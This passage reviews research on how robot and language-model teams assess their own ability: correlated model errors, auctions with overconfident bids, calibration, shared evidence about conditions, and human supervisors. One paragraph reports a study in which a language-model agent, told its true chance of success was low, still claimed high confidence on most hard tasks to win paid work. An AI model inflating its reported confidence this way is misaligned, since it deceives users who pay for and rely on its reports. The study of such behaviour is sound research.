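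Choosing better models may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. If the models' errors were independent, voting would reach about 95% even if each model were right only 70% of the time. When the models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

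At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a supervisor can't use that unless she knows which model to trust on each question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that even in a group of 67 models, every model missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that mistakes in an answer key would also make models appear wrong together, which may explain some of these shared errors. In its tests of numerical estimates, debate within teams of five reduced the spread of answers by 61% to 93%. A model that moves towards its teammates' answer adds no new evidence, so a supervisor who wants to use agreement as a sign of accuracy should collect the answers before the debate.

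### Allocating tasks by self-assessed ability

Teams can also use self-assessments to decide who does what. In a common method, each robot estimates the time or other resources it would need for a task, and the robot with the lowest estimate gets the task. Suppose robot A estimates 10 minutes for a delivery that will take it 20, and robot B correctly estimates 15. Robot A gets the delivery because it overestimates its own ability, and the delivery takes five minutes longer than it would have with robot B.

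In *Learning Task Performance in Market-Based Task Allocation*, Pippin and Christensen have the auctioneer learn a correction for each robot by comparing the times it bids with the times it takes. If robot A usually takes twice as long as it bids, the auctioneer counts its next bid of 10 minutes as 20 and gives the job to robot B if B's corrected bid is lower. They simulated teams of six in which two, three or four robots underestimated their times by a factor of about two or three. After 1,000 practice auctions, the corrections improved the team's ratio of rewards to costs by up to 10%.

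Pippin and Christensen had expected a larger gain from correcting the bids. But even without a correction, the overconfident robots fell behind, and their bids rose because each one included the time needed to finish the jobs already waiting. They therefore won fewer tasks. Teams with uncorrected bids also did better than robots that worked alone. If robot A underestimates its times only in mud, though, a single average correction will make it lose jobs on dry ground that it could do well.

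Overconfidence harms an auction most when some bidders exaggerate more than others, because equal exaggeration leaves the order of the bids unchanged. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) tested this with pairs of language models that reported their confidence in completing each step of a problem. The more confident model usually got the step, since cost only broke ties. *Agora* ran the auction with the models' raw confidence and with confidence calibrated on results from other tasks.

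| Test | Better model alone | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Figures in scientific papers (SPIQA) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| Visual mathematics (MathVision) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

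With raw confidence, the auction did worse than the better model alone on four of the five tests. Calibration reversed this, but some gains are less convincing than others. The gain on AIME amounts to about one problem, since the test has only 30. The MMLU-Pro figure appears to include feedback on which answers were right; without that feedback, it was 70.7%. On a sixth test, the auction beat a single model even with raw confidence.

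An auction can also produce overconfidence even when every member's estimates are right on average. Suppose three robots each have a 70% chance of doing a job, and each estimates 60%, 70% or 80% with equal probability. The highest of the three estimates averages about 77%, so the winner will usually have overestimated its chance. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse. The team can correct for it by comparing only the winning bids with the results.

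These corrections are less reliable if members change their reports to win work. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), researchers told a language-model agent its true chance of being right and let it choose what to report to a user, who paid a fee for delegated tasks. The agent reported high confidence on 56% of hard tasks, although it had been told its chance was low. The figure was 72% in conditions where the best strategy was to always claim high confidence.

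A team can track its members' progress instead of relying on their self-reports. *Adaptive Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams* (2020) describes a method that reassigns tasks according to the robots' observed progress, without a model of their abilities or surroundings. The method can respond only after a robot has lost time.

The team can also prepare for a possible failure without committing a second robot to the job. In simulations in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025), search robots sometimes needed help to clear debris, but discovered this only 50 seconds after they arrived. Sending a clearing robot with every risky search prevented most missed deadlines but kept the clearing robots from other work. The paper's method instead gives the clearing robots jobs near the risky searches. If a search robot meets debris,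 its estimate of the search's feasibility falls while it looks for another route, and recovers if it finds one.

### Sharing evidence about conditions

Robots that work in the same place can warn each other about it. Suppose fog covers an area on 10% of days, and a robot's camera checker raises an alarm 95% of the time in fog and 5% of the time in clear weather, perhaps because of a dirty lens. When the first robot raises an alarm, the chance of fog rises to:

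(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 68%

If fog would stop any robot, the other two should lower their estimates of their own chance of success from 90% to 32%, even if they haven't left yet. A second robot in the same area can help identify the cause. If its camera also raises an alarm, the chance of fog rises to 98%. If its images are clear, the chance of fog falls back to 10%, and the first robot probably has a dirty lens.

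The robots need to share which assumption failed as well as their chance of success. If one robot reports only that it will probably fail, the others can't tell whether it has met fog or has a flat battery. Alignment checkers already identify the failed assumption. *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* gives better teamwork as one reason for robots to know their limits, although each of its case studies involves a single robot.

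The calculation assumes that the two cameras produce false alarms independently. If both robots run the same software and it misclassifies dusk as fog, the second alarm adds little evidence.

### Checking a team's model in real time

Guerra, Guidi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Model Proficiency in Autonomous Agents*, describe a score that an agent could use to decide whether to work alone or with others. They presented it at a workshop of ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. The agent predicts its next sensor reading and compares the error it expected with the error it made:

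Score = |s² − e²| / s²

Here *s²* is the variance the model predicts for the reading, and *e²* is the squared error. If a model predicts an error of about 0.5 metres, a reading that is off by 0.5 metres scores 0, and one that is off by 2.7 metres scores about 28.

The researchers call 1/*s²* the model's proficiency, but it measures only the model's predicted precision. They simulated one agent over 50 time steps, with 100 runs, and gave it a correct model or one of several wrong ones. One wrong model had the highest predicted precision, yet its squared errors were about 100 times the predicted size. The score exposed such mismatches because it compares predicted errors with actual ones.

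A single reading isn't enough to tell a correct model from an overly cautious one, however. Even with a correct model, some readings fall close to the prediction and others far from it, so the score averages about 0.97 if the errors follow a bell curve. A model that expects errors ten times too large scores about 0.99. If the agent averages the squared errors over many readings before it calculates the score, the score falls towards 0 for the correct model but stays near 0.99 for the cautious one.

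*Model Proficiency in Centralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Guerra, Guidi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a team. Four simulated agents stood at the corners of a 30-metre square and measured their distance to a moving target. Obstacles blocked two agents' views of the target, adding 2.7 metres to one agent's readings and 0.07 metres to the other's. A central computer combined the readings to track the target. The researchers compared a model that included these errors with one in which every agent had a clear view.

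Both models predicted errors of the same size, but only the correct model's actual errors matched its prediction. The score identified the correct model, as did a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether readings fall in the unlikely parts of the predicted range more often than they should. A comparison using the target's true position, which a real team wouldn't know, gave the same result.

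Random noise in the readings had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, about seven times the smaller error. An agent would need roughly 400 readings to detect that error reliably, and each run had 100, so the test effectively had one misled agent. That agent can also be hard to find, because its bad readings shift the team's estimate of the target's position and make the other agents' correct readings look wrong too. The results compare models for the whole team and don't show how often the method would identify the right agent.

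The method also assumes that the correct model is among those the team has stored. It measures how well the team predicts its readings, not whether the team will complete its mission. *Proficiency-Driven Decision-Making for Networks of Autonomous Agents* (Guerra, Guidi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses proficiency scores to guide agents towards a destination. Teams without a central computer remain future work.

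### The person as a shared condition

A robot's chance of success often depends on help from a person, who may be looking after several robots. Suppose each of three robots has a 60% chance of finishing alone, and the person can rescue 75% of those that get stuck. Each robot can correctly report a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90% chance of success if she is free to help it. But if she has time to help only one, all three succeed only when none gets stuck (21.6%) or when one does and she rescues it (32.4%). The team's chance is therefore 54%, lower than the 73% found by multiplying the three robots' reports.

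*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) estimates how many robots a person can manage based on neglect tolerance, which is how well a robot keeps working while the person attends to something else. For example, if each robot works for four minutes after one minute of attention, the person can manage five robots in turn. If fog means that each robot works for only two minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the person can manage two.

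Fog can also affect the person's ability. If she helps the robots by looking through their cameras, she will see less just when they all need her. A team that assumes she succeeds as often in fog as in clear weather will overestimate its chances of success.

Robots could include a human teammate's workload and ability in a model that the whole team shares. *A Framework for Developing and Using Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Teams* (Scheutz, DeLoach and Adams, 2017) starts from research on human teams, whose members use such models to predict what their teammates will do and adjust their own behaviour. Frasca and colleagues (including Scheutz) note that a robot must combine probabilities differently when an action depends on another agent, as in a handover. The robot might hold out a bin at the right moment and still fail because its partner's hands are full.

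### Tests with people

Researchers have tested little of this with people. The auctions and tracking experiments included no people, and most user studies of self-assessment pair one person with one robot. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* warns that a report made before a long task can go out of date and lead a person to push a robot beyond its limits. A person working with several robots checks each one less often, so may rely on an old report for longer.

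An early exception is *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, by Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, which compared predictions with the results of a user guiding three robots through an exploration mission. They based the predictions on neglect tolerance and on how efficiently the interface let the user direct each robot. The researchers made these measurements, so the robots weren't assessing their own proficiency.

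In research on drone swarms, the operator often does the assessment. *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020) describes a system in which she scores each drone's performance, and the scores adjust the swarm's behavior so that faulty drones have less influence. She therefore has to watch every drone, which self-assessment should make unnecessary.

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) starts from the premise that people can help drones better if they know the conditions each one is flying in. In the study, online workers and seven people with drone experience watched videos of missions and answered questions about what was happening. It also examined how people respond when a drone gives incorrect information. Watching a video doesn't test whether a person can divide their attention between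 drones that need help at the same time.

It also doesn't test whether she can combine the robots' reports. Researchers could show people reports from three robots, each giving itself a 90% chance of arriving, tell them that all three will cross the same foggy valley, and ask how likely it is that at least one will arrive. Anyone who answers "almost certain" has treated the reports as independent.
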